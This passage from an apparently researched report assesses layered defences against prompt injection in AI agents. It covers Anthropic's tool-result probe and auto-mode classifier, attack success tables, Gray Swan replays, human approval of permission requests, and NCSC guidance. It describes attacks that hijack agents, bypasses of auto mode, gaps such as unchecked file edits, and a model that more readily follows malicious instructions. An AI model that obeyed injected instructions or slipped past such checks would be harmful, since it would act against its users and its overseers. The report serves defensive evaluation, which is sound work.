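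Google and Microsoft disclose less about the risk that remains. VentureBeat noted in a comparison of the companies' disclosures that Google's document on Gemini 3 reports improvements over earlier models but no absolute attack success rates. Microsoft combines a detector with fixed blocks on certain images and links. The best public evidence so far about this combination is the repeated leaks from Copilot, which show only that it can fail.

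### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measurements. In auto mode, its programming agent, Claude Code, combines a filter on tool results with the action classifier described earlier. The first filter, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results before the agent reads them. According to Anthropic, if a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe passes it on with a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. The agent therefore still receives the electricity bill if the probe flags it by mistake.

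In September 2026, Anthropic reported how Claude Fable 5.1 performed with and without these safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The browser test allowed ten attempts per scenario, with attacks developed on an older model. In the table, the safeguard is the probe in the first three rows and auto mode in the last.

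| Test | Successful attempts, no safeguard | Successful attempts, safeguard | Scenarios broken, no safeguard | Scenarios broken, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

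Against the stronger coding attacker, the probe blocked more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but it stopped every attempt in only two more scenarios. An attacker who succeeds one time in eight will nearly always get through at least once in 200 attempts. Anthropic describes this test as much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, where repeated attempts risk detection.

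The browser test's result of no successful attacks needs the same caution as SPILLWAY's. Ten attempts at one scenario are not independent, so it is safer to count only the 110 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.7 percent on the attack success rate. The attacker also had no chance to adapt to auto mode. In an earlier test of auto mode on Claude Opus 5, all 720 attacks failed. But Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Johann Rehberger later got attacks through in three or four runs out of five.

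Anthropic's results for other models show that multiplying the success rates for separate layers can overstate how much protection they give together. Against the stronger attacker, the probe reduced the attack success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 percent, about a fifth of its original level. On Sonnet 5, the rate without the probe was 19.47 percent. The same proportional reduction would have lowered it to 3.9 percent, but the rate with the probe was 15.76 percent, about four times as high. The attacks that still worked on Sonnet 5 may mostly have been ones the probe missed too, or Sonnet 5 may have responded less to the probe's warnings.

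One safeguard can weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that detects misuse for hacking and passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through a response from Opus 4.8. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The requests that triggered the classifier may have contained more effective attacks, so the switch to the older model may not fully explain the difference. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

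Anthropic also published results from an outside test in which Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0 percent of the time on Fable 5.1 and 4.8 percent on Opus 5. The most resistant model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2 percent rate, and most of the rest were between 24 and 53 percent. The Claude models ran without their probes, while the others may have had their public services' safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that it follows some malicious instructions more readily than earlier models did.

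### People as a layer

Many designs make human approval the last layer. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* describes a controlled study in which Anthropic replaced one permission request in each of 1,053 testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode's classifier caught 89 percent. If the two made independent errors, adding human review to the classifier would reduce the share missed from 11 percent to 9.5 percent, a small gain for a great many interruptions. People might do better with fewer requests to review, but the study did not test that.

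*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a higher miss rate than the 17 percent Anthropic had reported, partly because the system did not check file edits. Calculations of the combined protection from several layers assume that every attack has to get past every layer, but a layer cannot stop an action it never examines.

### Official guidance

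Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to plan for attacks that get through. Its technical director David C doubts that a complete fix will ever exist. He says organisations can make attacks less likely and less harmful, but no product removes the remaining risk, and a language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that can't tolerate it. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

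His preference for fixed limits on actions fits the results of testing SPILLWAY's parts. Among methods that only make injection harder, he thinks marking untrusted text as data can help, but he is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can endlessly rephrase a request. SPILLWAY's sanitiser is partly such a list, which is tolerable while the target check backs it up but riskier when the judge's decision depends on what the sanitiser caught.

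David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the user has no right to make payments from the user's account, so an agent that has read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to make any either.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that decisions about memory, tool permissions and delegation between agents can contain these weaknesses or amplify them. Red Hat warns that guardrails become brittle if the model has broad credentials that are always active. It also recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever a developer changes the model, the prompts or the rules, because a change to one part can bring back a failure that another part had covered.

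Using several layers also gives the operator more chances to notice an attack. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine their attempts, so he advises logging failed tool calls and responding to them. For example, a refused payment to an unknown account shows that some text got past the input filters and led the model to attempt the payment. The operator can then find the email that caused it before the attacker sends a better one.
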